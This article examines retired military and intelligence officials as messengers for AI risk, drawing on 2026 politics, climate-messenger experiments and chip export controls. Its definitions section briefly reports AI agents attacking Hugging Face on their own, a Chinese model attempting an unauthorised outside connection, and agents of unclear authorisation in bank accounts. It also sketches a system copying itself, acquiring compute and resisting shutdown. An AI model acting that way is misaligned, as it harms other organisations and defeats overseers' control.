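# Former military and intelligence officials as messengers for AI risk

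## Who these messengers are and what they are asked to do

Retired generals, former intelligence chiefs and former political appointees take part in the American debate about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by signing open letters, testifying before Congress and leading advocacy groups. Campaigners value them because they assume conservatives who might ignore a computer scientist will listen to a soldier. Critics worry that politicians who hear about AI from former military and intelligence officials may focus more on China than on AI systems that escape human control.

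The term *former official* covers retired military officers, former intelligence officials and former national-security appointees when they speak as private persons. Their backgrounds qualify them to speak about different things. A retired general knows how armed forces adopt new weapons, how orders travel down a chain of command, and how equipment behaves when tired people use it under pressure. This experience helps him judge whether a commander could supervise an AI system in battle, but it hardly helps him explain why a language model acquires one goal rather than another in training. A former intelligence chief knows what foreign governments were trying to build or steal when he left office, and how well American agencies could see it. Outsiders can rarely check his claims because the evidence stays classified, and his knowledge becomes outdated. A former appointee, such as an under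 secretary of defence, knows which office can issue which rule and who will object. He is also identified with a party because a president chose him.

None of these posts involves training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. A former official who later joins the board of a company that trains them gains some knowledge of that work, but also a stake in the outcome.

### What "a national-security risk" can mean

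*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The Associated Press wrote in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that the system did this "on its own".

*Loss of control* goes further, because it means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot restore it, or can do so only with great difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face ended, so it was not a loss of control in this sense. A clear case would be a system that copies itself onto outside servers, obtains its own computing power and survives every attempt to shut it down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) listed replication, acquiring resources and autonomous AI research among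 the things that reviewers might examine before a release.

*Misuse* is deliberate harm that people do with AI. For example, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in spring 2026 because hackers might have used it to attack critical infrastructure (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

The *competition agenda* is a set of policies to counter the danger from a rival state, China, by keeping the United States ahead of it. These policies include export controls on chips, faster military adoption of AI and protection against theft. Former officials argued for part of this agenda in July 2026, when they told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

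A politician who calls AI a national-security risk may have any of these in mind, or several at once. A letter of 17 November 2026 on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the administration to act against AI-enabled cyber threats. bdnews24, in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), identified the writers as Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. They cited four developments. The first was potential misuse, since AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and attackers could exploit such flaws. The second, large data breaches in Japan, also pointed to human attackers. The third was that banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts and could not always tell whether the customer had sent them, which might be misuse, misalignment or merely an overeager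 assistant. The fourth was that researchers at the firm Cohere had seen Qwen, a Chinese model, attempt an unauthorised connection to a server in China. The senators conceded that this did not establish deliberate malice, and some readers will attribute it to a software fault while others will suspect the Chinese government.

Politicians also use the same phrase to support opposite policies. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development, saying the country would "lose our edge to China", with serious implications for national security (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). ABC News reported that week that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a "national security framework" along with slower development, so that the government could catch up (*Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters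 on key tech issues*, 2026).

The ambiguity matters when somebody has to write a rule. A government can respond to misuse by restricting access to a model and speeding up software repairs, but neither measure helps much if the problem starts with the developer's own system while it is still inside the laboratory. After the Hugging Face attack, Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and other advocates addressed that case in the *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026). They proposed rules that would open companies' internal capabilities, tests and incidents to outside view. Advocates of the competition agenda may call for building faster, which anybody worried about loss of control would say makes things worse.

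### Why an audience believes a speaker

People who cannot judge a claim about AI will often judge the speaker instead. They may ask whether the speaker is in a position to know (perceived expertise) and whether the speaker would tell the truth (perceived trustworthiness). A speaker can easily be seen as having one without the other. Executives of AI companies know more about frontier models than almost anyone, and in September 2026 several of them asked for government oversight. Vice President JD Vance questioned their motives but not their knowledge, telling reporters that this felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse" (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

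Shared identity also makes a warning more believable, because the listener assumes that the speaker has the same loyalties and is not covertly attacking them. People also discount a statement less when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, but this depends largely on what they think those interests are. A company that asks for regulation seems to be arguing against its own profits, until the listener suspects that the new rules would hurt its smaller competitors more.

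Many conservatives plausibly trust retired officers and identify with them, though researchers would need to measure how much of either carries over to AI. Whether an officer speaks against his own interest depends on the message. A general will surprise people if he asks for limits on a technology that the armed forces want, but not if he says that China is catching up and the Pentagon needs more money, least of all if he advises a defence contractor.

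A retired general lacks technical knowledge of how models come to behave as they do. His expertise is close to the subject when he speaks about misuse by a foreign military or the competition agenda, but thin when he speaks about misalignment. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of officials put the odds of loss of control at one in ten or more, but a career in defence gives them little basis for such an estimate. An audience may overlook this gap and believe the general anyway. Or he may be aware of it himself and keep to what he knows, such as adversaries, theft and readiness. In that case, the background that earns him the hearing campaigners hope for would also pull his message towards China, as their critics fear, though this is conjecture.

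### Three conservative audiences

The conservatives such messengers want to reach include three groups that disagreed with one another about AI in 2026: Republican voters, Republican members of Congress, and the Trump administration with its outside allies. The last two groups were also divided internally.

Voters were the most favourable to oversight. *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reported a poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, in which 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. In May, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, released higher figures for Republican voters. Kahn reported that 79% favoured government safety tests before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security.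 The institute is an interested party, so its exact figures deserve caution. The gap between the two figures also doesn't prove that a national-security *frame* (the aspect of an issue that a message stresses, whoever delivers it) works, because the two questions proposed different powers.

Agreement weakens as the danger becomes less familiar. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reported an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down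 and accept falling behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping a lead over other countries. Most Republican voters already accept testing, so a messenger who only persuades them of that changes little. A persuasive speaker could still make a difference on extinction and slower development.

Republicans in Congress had no common position. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that Speaker Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Senator Jim Banks came close to raising loss of control in June, when he urged the administration to take account of AI that improves itself without human help, according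 to Bloomberg Government in *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will control hearings and subpoenas from January, as IBTimes UK noted in *About Four in 10 Republican Voters Say Congress Isn't Doing Enough*. Republican votes will still matter a great deal, because Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto.

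Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles worked privately for some oversight, as Curi (2026) found in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House AI adviser until March, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow AI companies down.

### The May letter and the president's September statements

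The quarrel among Trump's allies became public in May 2026, when Humans First, a conservative group, organised a letter to the president with more than 60 signatures. The best-known signer was Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist and the host of a popular podcast. The signers asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). In drawing a comparison with nuclear systems and aviation, they named only dangers from misuse: help with biological weapons, break-ins at critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets.

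The letter used the language of national security and "America First", and described AI executives as "unelected elites". Few of its prominent signers had a military or intelligence career. The Decoder, in *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, listed the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, several heads of conservative organisations, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. These signers offered a shared identity instead. The letter is a useful comparison for the retired officers because it combined a security frame with conservative credentials rather than military ones.

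The signers did not get what they wanted. On 21 May Trump postponed a much milder order, which would have let companies voluntarily submit models for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn attributes the reversal to last-minute calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. The order he signed in June set up a voluntary framework and stated that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

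On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. It was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules, according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He called warnings that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX" and claimed that the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. He argued that only China would gain from restrictions. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers nevertheless told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story in *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

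Trump was answering technology executives, above all Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development two days earlier. His posts are poor evidence of how he would receive the same warning from a retired general, but they do show how far he and Bannon's co-signers disagreed on substance. The voluntary accord Trump signed with AI companies at the end of September did not resolve that disagreement. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight board by 31 January 2027. The accord lets the companies hire the auditors themselves, whereas the signers in May had wanted the government to approve each dangerous model.

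### Two questions, and what would answer them

The *messenger effect* is the change in an audience's opinion that comes from who delivers a message, when the message itself stays the same. To test whether a former official's background makes a warning about AI more credible to conservatives, a researcher would give randomly chosen groups of Republican voters the same text and vary only whether it is signed by a retired general, an AI scientist or nobody. Researchers have run experiments with military messengers on climate change. Real letters don't isolate the messenger effect, because a general usually frames the issue in his own way, so the text changes along with the signature. Polls on regulation don't measure it because they leave the messenger out.

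Such an experiment would be hard to run on senators or cabinet members. Evidence about them has to come from records and testimony, such as a member citing a former official and then altering a bill, or a participant recalling what changed a decision. Timing alone proves little. For example, officials had already spent weeks negotiating the order of May 2026 when Bannon's letter arrived. If Trump had signed the order on 21 May, the letter's signers could have wrongly claimed credit for it.

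Advocacy by former officials may shift attention from loss of control to competition with China. Scholars of international relations call it *securitisation* when people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, and the worry is that for AI those measures will be the competition agenda. Testing this would mean comparing what former officials asked for with what legislators and journalists took up, and tracking the share of hearings and bills that deal with each danger over time. More talk of China would not be enough evidence, since it may add to talk about loss of control without displacing any. Also, Trump and Johnson raised China without prompting from a retired general. Some former officials have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for limits on AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a career in national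 security does not by itself determine which danger someone warns about.

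## Retired officers on climate change, and what experiments show about military messengers

In September 2006 the CNA Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that includes the Center for Naval Analyses, convened a Military Advisory Board of 11 retired admirals and generals to study climate change. The board is the closest precedent for former officials who warn about AI, because its members also spoke outside their own profession and hoped to reach sceptics. Political scientists later ran experiments on climate messages from generals and soldiers, which come closer to measuring the messenger's effect than any evidence from the campaign itself.

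### The Military Advisory Board and its two reports

Sherri Goodman, who was deputy under secretary of defence for environmental security in the 1990s, founded and directed the board. The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, reports that the officers deliberated for eight months. CNA's researchers compiled the text under the board's direction and review, according to *Report Calls Global Warming 'Serious National Security Threat'* (Environmental Protection, 2007).

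Retired General Gordon Sullivan, the Army's chief of staff from 1991 to 1995, chaired the board. He did not claim to be a climate expert. Sullivan (2007) said in *Testimony Before the U.S. House of Representatives Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight* that the board's task was "to learn as much as we could in a relatively short period".

On 16 April 2007 the board published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*. Its members called climate change a "threat multiplier", a term that Goodman and Emanuel (2024) credit to Goodman. They meant that warming would rarely start a war by itself but would worsen existing problems in fragile regions. Shortages of food and water would push people across borders, weak governments would fail, and extremists would recruit where they had failed. Rising seas also put the armed forces' coastal bases at risk. The officers looked 30 to 40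 years ahead, which CNA described as the time it takes to develop new military capabilities.

The retired officers had only just learned the science of climate change, so they based their case on their experience of planning under uncertainty. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Lawrence Farrell told an audience at the Wilson Center that military planners consider every risk the country may face, and that climate change was now one of them. An officer who argues this way only has to persuade people that the danger is plausible and that prudent commanders prepare for plausible dangers. He doesn't have to settle what the climate will do. Former officials can make the same argument about AI without explaining how a model comes to have one goal rather than another.

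Sullivan also told reporters that the officers were "not your traditional environmentalists," according to Government Executive's *Panel says climate change poses security threat* (2007). He was appealing to listeners who distrusted environmentalists and implying that people like him would not raise such an alarm without good reason.

The board, which by then had 16 members, published a sequel in May 2014. They described climate change as a "catalyst for conflict", which Mogelgaard (2014), in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*, read as a more direct and immediate risk than the one in the first report. Davenport (2014) reported in *Climate Change Deemed Growing Security Threat By Military Researchers* that the officers said drought in the Middle East and Africa was already leading to conflicts over food and water. This is a bolder claim than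 the one made in 2007, because it treats climate change as a contributing cause of particular current conflicts. At the launch, which the Wilson Center hosted under the title *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change*, retired Rear Admiral David Titley again argued from the need to plan, saying that officers would be "professionally negligent" if they did not plan for changes of this size.

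### What Congress, the Pentagon and Republican voters did

Sullivan testified before a House select committee two days after publication (*Testimony of General Gordon R. Sullivan, USA (Ret.)*, 2007) and before a House science subcommittee that September. Goodman testified for the board before the Senate Budget Committee in July 2014, and said she represented the "collective wisdom" of its admirals and generals as well as her own views (*The Cost of Inaction*, 2014).

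Over the next decade the armed forces took up climate change. The Pentagon's 2010 four-yearly defence review treated global warming as a key issue. In the defence authorisation act for 2018, Congress ordered the Pentagon to name the ten bases most at risk from climate change, and the department concluded that more than half of its mission-essential installations were vulnerable, according to Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) in *A call to arms for climate change?*. Lloyd Austin, defence secretary under President Biden, called the climate crisis existential, as quoted by the host interviewing Goodman in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The U.S. Military Is Taking the Fight to Climate Change*.

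It is hard to tell how much of this the retired officers caused. The naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, was flooding about ten times a year by 2017, and floodwater partly submerged the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska in March 2019. Pentagon officials would have noticed these problems without a report from CNA. The department's interest also did not last. After Austin left office, the veterans' advocacy group voteveterans complained in *The Climate Crisis Will Cost Our Troops* that the Defense Department "used to care".

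Congress did not limit emissions, however. The board issued a further report, on energy, while Congress was debating the Waxman–Markey bill to cap greenhouse gases. In *Military Leaders Warn of Climate Change Again*, a writer for Discover magazine wondered why the officers were not more visible in that debate if they thought the danger so grave. The House passed the bill in June 2009, but it never came to a vote in the Senate. The measures that did survive dealt with flooded runways and vulnerable bases, and a legislator can support those without accepting any limit on emissions. Similarly, a legislator could fund the protection of AI laboratories from spies without restricting the systems that developers build.

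More than a decade after the first report, Republican and Democratic voters were far apart on climate change. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) cites a survey in which 95% of liberal Democrats believed that human-caused climate change was real, compared with 40% of conservative Republicans. It also cites Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), who found that the partisan divide was widening. This does not prove that the officers persuaded nobody, since Republican opinion might have hardened even more without them, and most voters had probably never heard of the board. Testing whether a military messenger can persuade conservatives who do hear the message requires an experiment.

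### A security frame without a messenger

In December 2010 researchers gave each of 1,127 Americans one of three articles about climate change. The articles differed only in whether they stressed its risks to the environment, public health or national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

The national security article made the two groups of readers who most doubted climate change angrier than either of the other articles did. Both groups leaned conservative, and campaigners had assumed that national security would appeal to conservatives. One of the two sentences that angered these readers most cited the Pentagon's own defence review. The relationship between anger and support for cutting American emissions differed between groups of readers, but the researchers expected anger among doubters to work against climate policy. They suspected that some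 readers felt manipulated, as though a cause they cared about was being used to sell them one they disliked, and suggested that a messenger who suited the national security frame might fare better.

### Generals, scientists and politicians with the same text

Bolsen and colleagues took up that suggestion in July 2018 and varied both the messenger and the frame. They recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read an appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. Half of the versions focused on migration and war, and the other half on floods, droughts and wildfires. The researchers attributed each version to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, or "some groups", which made ten groups of about 185 participants. Within each frame only the attribution changed, so comparing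 two messengers comes close to isolating the messenger's effect.

Attributing the security appeal to military leaders had one clear effect on Republicans. Those who read this version rated climate change as a greater threat to national security, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, than Republicans who saw no named source, who averaged 2.09. They were also less inclined to think that politics drives climate research.

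Support for new energy laws rose by only 0.13 on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.36. The experiment was too small to show whether support rose or fell, since the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of about 0.8. Republican politicians seemed to raise support more, by about half a point, but only when they spoke about the environment and only by a lenient statistical test.

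When military leaders delivered the environmental appeal instead, they barely changed how Republicans saw the threat to national security. Those readers became slightly more likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax, although this result also depends on the lenient test. Bolsen and colleagues suggest that a messenger's influence on a belief may depend on whether the audience sees the messenger as an expert on that subject. If this holds for AI, a general would have more influence when talking about enemy hackers than about misalignment.

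The results give campaigners little reason to choose generals specifically to reach the right. Republicans who read the security appeal moved by 0.47 points and Democrats by 0.28, a gap that chance could easily produce. With the environmental appeal, Democrats moved by 0.57 points and Republicans by 0.13.

The Center for Climate & Security (2019), a policy institute that argues for treating climate change as a security problem, highlighted the finding that military and Republican leaders had strengthened the messages most. The finding is real but fragile. Only about 57 Republicans received the security appeal from each messenger. For Republicans alone, Bolsen and colleagues made 56 comparisons and marked 14 as significant at some level. They used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass, but marked changes in either direction as significant. Chance alone would then produce about 11 significant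 results. The 0.47-point rise is more trustworthy than the rest because the researchers had predicted it and it would narrowly pass an ordinary two-tailed test.

### An ordinary soldier instead of a general

Motta and colleagues ran a similar experiment in May 2019 with 1,702 adults from an online panel, using quotas to match the population on age, race, education and other traits. They too varied messenger and frame. They chose a soldier with ten years in the Army as their military messenger rather than a general, reasoning that an ordinary soldier might look less political because both parties had used retired senior officers as campaign spokesmen. In one version he described the environmental dangers of climate change, and in another the dangers to national security. A climate scientist wrote two matching articles. A fifth group read about the history of baseball.

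Among the most conservative respondents, 38% of those who read the soldier's security article believed that humans cause climate change, compared with 16% of those who read about baseball. Concern was also higher, at 31% compared with 19%. The researchers found no effect on conservatives' policy views, whoever wrote the article.

But the baseball group had read nothing about climate change. The rise from 16% to 38% therefore combines the effects of the soldier, the security frame and reading any article on the subject. Motta and colleagues give figures only for the first and last rows of the table below. The three rows in between are calculated from their published regression coefficients.

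| What the most conservative respondents read | Believe that humans cause climate change | See it as very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| History of baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

Replacing the scientist with the soldier changed beliefs about the cause of climate change by about one percentage point. Most of the gain in those beliefs came from reading any article, and the security frame added a little more. On concern, the soldier did about four points better than the scientist when writing about security and about four points worse when writing about the environment. These differences between messengers are well within the experiment's margin of error, though the pattern on concern resembles what Bolsen and colleagues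 found for generals, who also did better when they spoke about security.

Even this difference of a few points can't be attributed to the soldier alone. His article appeared in a mock-up of *The Military Times* and the scientist's in *Scientific American*, so readers may have responded to the publication as much as to the author.

The two experiments produced different results for scientists who spoke about national security. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, hearing from these climate scientists made readers less convinced that climate change was happening and less supportive of new laws. In Motta and colleagues' experiment, a scientist who gave the same kind of warning persuaded strong conservatives about as well as a soldier did. This literature is not enough to conclude that AI researchers should leave national security arguments to military officers.

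Motta and colleagues add that such experiments probably overstate the effect these messengers have in everyday life. Their participants had to stay on the article for at least 20 seconds and answered questions immediately afterwards. In everyday life, a conservative would also hear politicians play down the threat, and might forget the soldier within days.

### Military advice on war, and endorsements in elections

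Experiments on the use of force have larger samples and a simpler design. In the summer of 2012, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver asked 5,500 adults about real and hypothetical interventions abroad. Brookings' *Which Military Opinions to Listen To* explains that they varied only the information about the military. Some respondents learned that military leaders favoured the intervention, some that they opposed it, and some were told nothing about the military's view. Military opposition cut public support by seven percentage points, and approval raised it by three. The effect was greatest among Republicans, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank.

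This is better evidence for campaigners than the climate experiments, because it does single out Republicans. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) used nearly 12,000 interviews and again found that military opposition moved people more than military support. They describe the effect as a nudge. They attribute it mainly to military leaders' influence on whether people see a mission as legitimate, and less to their influence on whether people expect it to succeed.

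Some of that authority would probably not extend to AI. *Do Soldiers Get a Say*, a study of four democracies, found that public support for an operation depends on whether people believe the soldiers favour it. Respondents thought that willing soldiers fight better, and they disliked sending unwilling ones into danger. Those reasons apply to a war, and perhaps to an order to trust an AI system in battle, but they have little to do with how a company tests a language model. Believing that soldiers opposed an operation had a larger effect than believing they favoured it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a general to urge restraint. People may expect officers to favour action, and so take more notice when one advises against it.

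In July 2012, the same three researchers told part of a national sample about election endorsements from members of the military and veterans, then asked the whole sample how it would vote. The experiment varied the messenger and did not involve framing. *Military Campaigns* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2012) reports that the endorsements disproportionately helped Barack Obama, although Democrats are not the party most people associate with the armed forces. The researchers judged the effect large enough to matter only in a close race. The result fits the idea that a surprising endorsement carries more weight than an expected one, but does not prove it.

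Veterans can also reassure people about matters other than war. In *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period*, an experiment on the 2024 elections, Espinoza had some participants read that officials were recruiting veterans as poll workers. These participants worried less about fraud and voters' safety. Because the veterans were being recruited to do a job and made no argument, the experiment tested trust in them as people, not their ability to persuade.

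### Whether political activity uses up the trust

A campaign that relies on retired officers depends on public trust in the armed forces, which has been considerable. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq widened the gap between public confidence in the military and in elected officials, according to *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025). Many people also defer to the military on decisions that belong to civilians. In the late 1990s, about 30% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats strongly agreed that civilians should have the final say on the use of force. By 2021, this had fallen to 15% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats, the defence policy website War on the Rocks reported.

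Golby, Dropp and Feaver warned in 2013 that if politicians exploited this, the public might come to see the military as one more interest group. Based on their work on elections, they added that endorsements could damage the military's reputation for staying out of party politics. They still recommended more testimony before Congress, where officers can give measured and qualified advice in the open.

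The warning is not a measurement of decline. Deference on the use of force had grown by 2021, after retired officers had endorsed candidates for years, which is some evidence against the warning. But such deference is not the same as confidence in the institution, and trust might have grown faster without the endorsements. The worry does apply to AI. A retired general who testifies about loss of control probably does little harm to trust in the armed forces. One who joins a campaign against the companies or politicians of one party gives that party's supporters a reason to discount the next general as well.

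### How many Republicans a good experiment needs

Most effects in this literature are small, and detecting them takes large samples. Suppose 50% of Republicans support mandatory testing of frontier AI models when they read an unsigned text, and a retired general's signature would raise this to 54%. A four-point gain is realistic, as it falls between the three- and seven-point gains that military leaders achieved on the use of force.

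Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. They also accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.54, while 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation is about 7.85 × 0.4984 ÷ 0.0016, or roughly 2,450 Republicans in each group and 4,900 in all. About 31% of Motta and colleagues' sample were Republicans, so a general survey with the same share would need nearly 16,000 respondents, unless the researchers recruited Republicans separately. Adding a third group that read the text under an AI scientist's name would require another 2,450 Republicans.

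The experiment by Bolsen and colleagues had only 57 Republicans per group. With groups that size, researchers asking a yes-or-no question would detect a true four-point effect about 7% of the time. A difference would have to reach about 18 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true effect more than fourfold. This is a good reason to be suspicious of large effects from small experiments.

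Researchers need an even larger sample to show that generals persuade Republicans more than they persuade Democrats. If the difference between the parties is again four points, they need about 4,900 people in each of four groups, or nearly 20,000 in total.

Most polls on AI name no messenger, so even a large sample can't show whether former military and intelligence officials are persuasive on AI risk. The Georgia poll on regulation measured what Republicans already thought, not whose argument would change their minds. Asking people whether they trust generals on AI would measure the generals' reputation, but people are not reliable judges of what will persuade them. Comparing a poll that mentions national security with one that doesn't would not isolate the effect of the mention, since the polls usually also differ in other wording, date and sample. Surveys of national-security professionals,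 like the one from 2026, record what potential messengers believe but not how audiences respond to them.

### How far the results carry over to AI

These experiments deal with climate change, war and elections, not AI, and no participant read a warning specifically from a retired general. Bolsen and colleagues described "military leaders", Motta and colleagues used a fictional soldier, and Golby and his co-authors cited senior military leaders. A former official who sits on a company's board or runs an advocacy group might be more or less effective than any of these messengers.

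How well former officials can persuade people about AI risk depends largely on how partisan the issue becomes. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) ran nine experiments on subjects that included climate change and the rise of China. They expected people to take in information from almost any source when the parties do not disagree sharply, and to rely on their own party when the parties do. The results ranged from cases where even nonpartisan experts, or experts from the opposing party, could change people's minds to cases where only messages attributed to a party had any effect.

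In 2026 AI was still much less partisan than climate change, judging by the polls on regulation and hacking. If Guisinger and Saunders are right, a computer scientist might therefore persuade Republicans about as well as a general, and campaigners would not yet need generals. That could change if more Republican voters follow the president in calling warnings about AI a hoax. A general would then help only if Republicans saw him as one of their own, and a Republican senator would probably help more. The experiment by Bolsen and colleagues is consistent with this, since Republican politicians were the only messengers who seemed to raise Republican support for new laws.

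People have also had less time to form opinions about AI than they had about climate change by 2018, so a good messenger may be able to change them more easily. But neither climate experiment shows that a military messenger raised conservatives' support for a policy, and persuasion about AI is most needed on policy. To win Republican voters over to slower AI development, a general would have to change what they want the government to do, not just how worried they are.

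Military messengers are most persuasive about national security, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI risk. Republicans who heard from generals about climate change saw it as a greater danger to national security but changed their minds about little else. By analogy, a former intelligence chief could probably make conservatives more worried about stolen models and foreign hackers, but he might have much less success warning them about a system that escapes its developers' control. An experiment could test this by giving Republicans a warning about either Chinese theft or loss of control, attributed to either a general or an AI scientist, and then asking which policies they support.

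## Former officials on chips, espionage and the race with China

Several former officials who speak publicly about AI mainly argue that China must not catch up. They usually ask for tighter controls on the chips used to train and run AI models, or for better protection against Chinese spies. Leading Republicans on the congressional committees that deal with China already largely agreed with them, but the Trump administration was harder to persuade.

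### How chip export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods American companies need a licence to sell abroad. A company that wants to sell China an AI chip above the performance thresholds BIS sets has to apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that sellers may not supply without permission.

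Chipmakers can design products to fit under a threshold. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, made a chip for China called the H20. David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) that the H20's fast memory made it useful for running AI models on a large scale. Feith is a former deputy assistant secretary of state who also directed technology policy at the National Security Council. He now works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

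Even if direct sales are blocked, China can get the same computing power in other ways. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his statement to the House Intelligence Committee later that summer, Feith said China should not be able to "buy, rent, smuggle, steal, or build" its way around the controls. Renting is the hardest of these to cover with a system designed for goods that cross borders, because a Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without the chips ever entering China. Smugglers move chips through shell companies and freight forwarders. Feith cited an estimate that they had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power.

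To build its own chips, China needs machines that only a few companies make, several of them Dutch or Japanese. The United States can restrict its own firms, but it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict theirs. It can also claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, but allies resent such claims.

The rules are so complex that officials can open a gap by accident. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved its restrictions on Chinese firms abroad into a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without replacing it. Feith believes that for months afterwards the subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Malaysia and Singapore could buy Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, although Trump had said no Chinese buyer should have them. BIS issued guidance against such sales on 31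 May 2026.

### The letter against H20 sales

The administration blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. On 28 July, 20 people wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to restore the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter, and Brad Carson, the group's leader, signed first. Ten of the others listed a former government post or a military rank. They included Feith; retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery; Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency; and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The rest were mostly think-tank researchers, plus a magazine editor and an investor.

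The signers' technical argument was about inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Recent reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they need much more inference than earlier models did. The signers said that the H20 was better at inference than the H100, which the administration did not allow China to have. They expected China's armed forces to use both the chips and the models that ran on them. They also argued that the world's factories could make only so many AI chips, so each H20 sent to China took capacity from American developers. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had together ordered $16 billion worth of H20s.

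The signers did not mention misalignment or loss of control, which is unsurprising in a letter about one chip. The following year, Carson's group did ask the government to look at self-replication and autonomous AI research. But the argument about scarce capacity supports faster American development, and most people worried about loss of control want the opposite.

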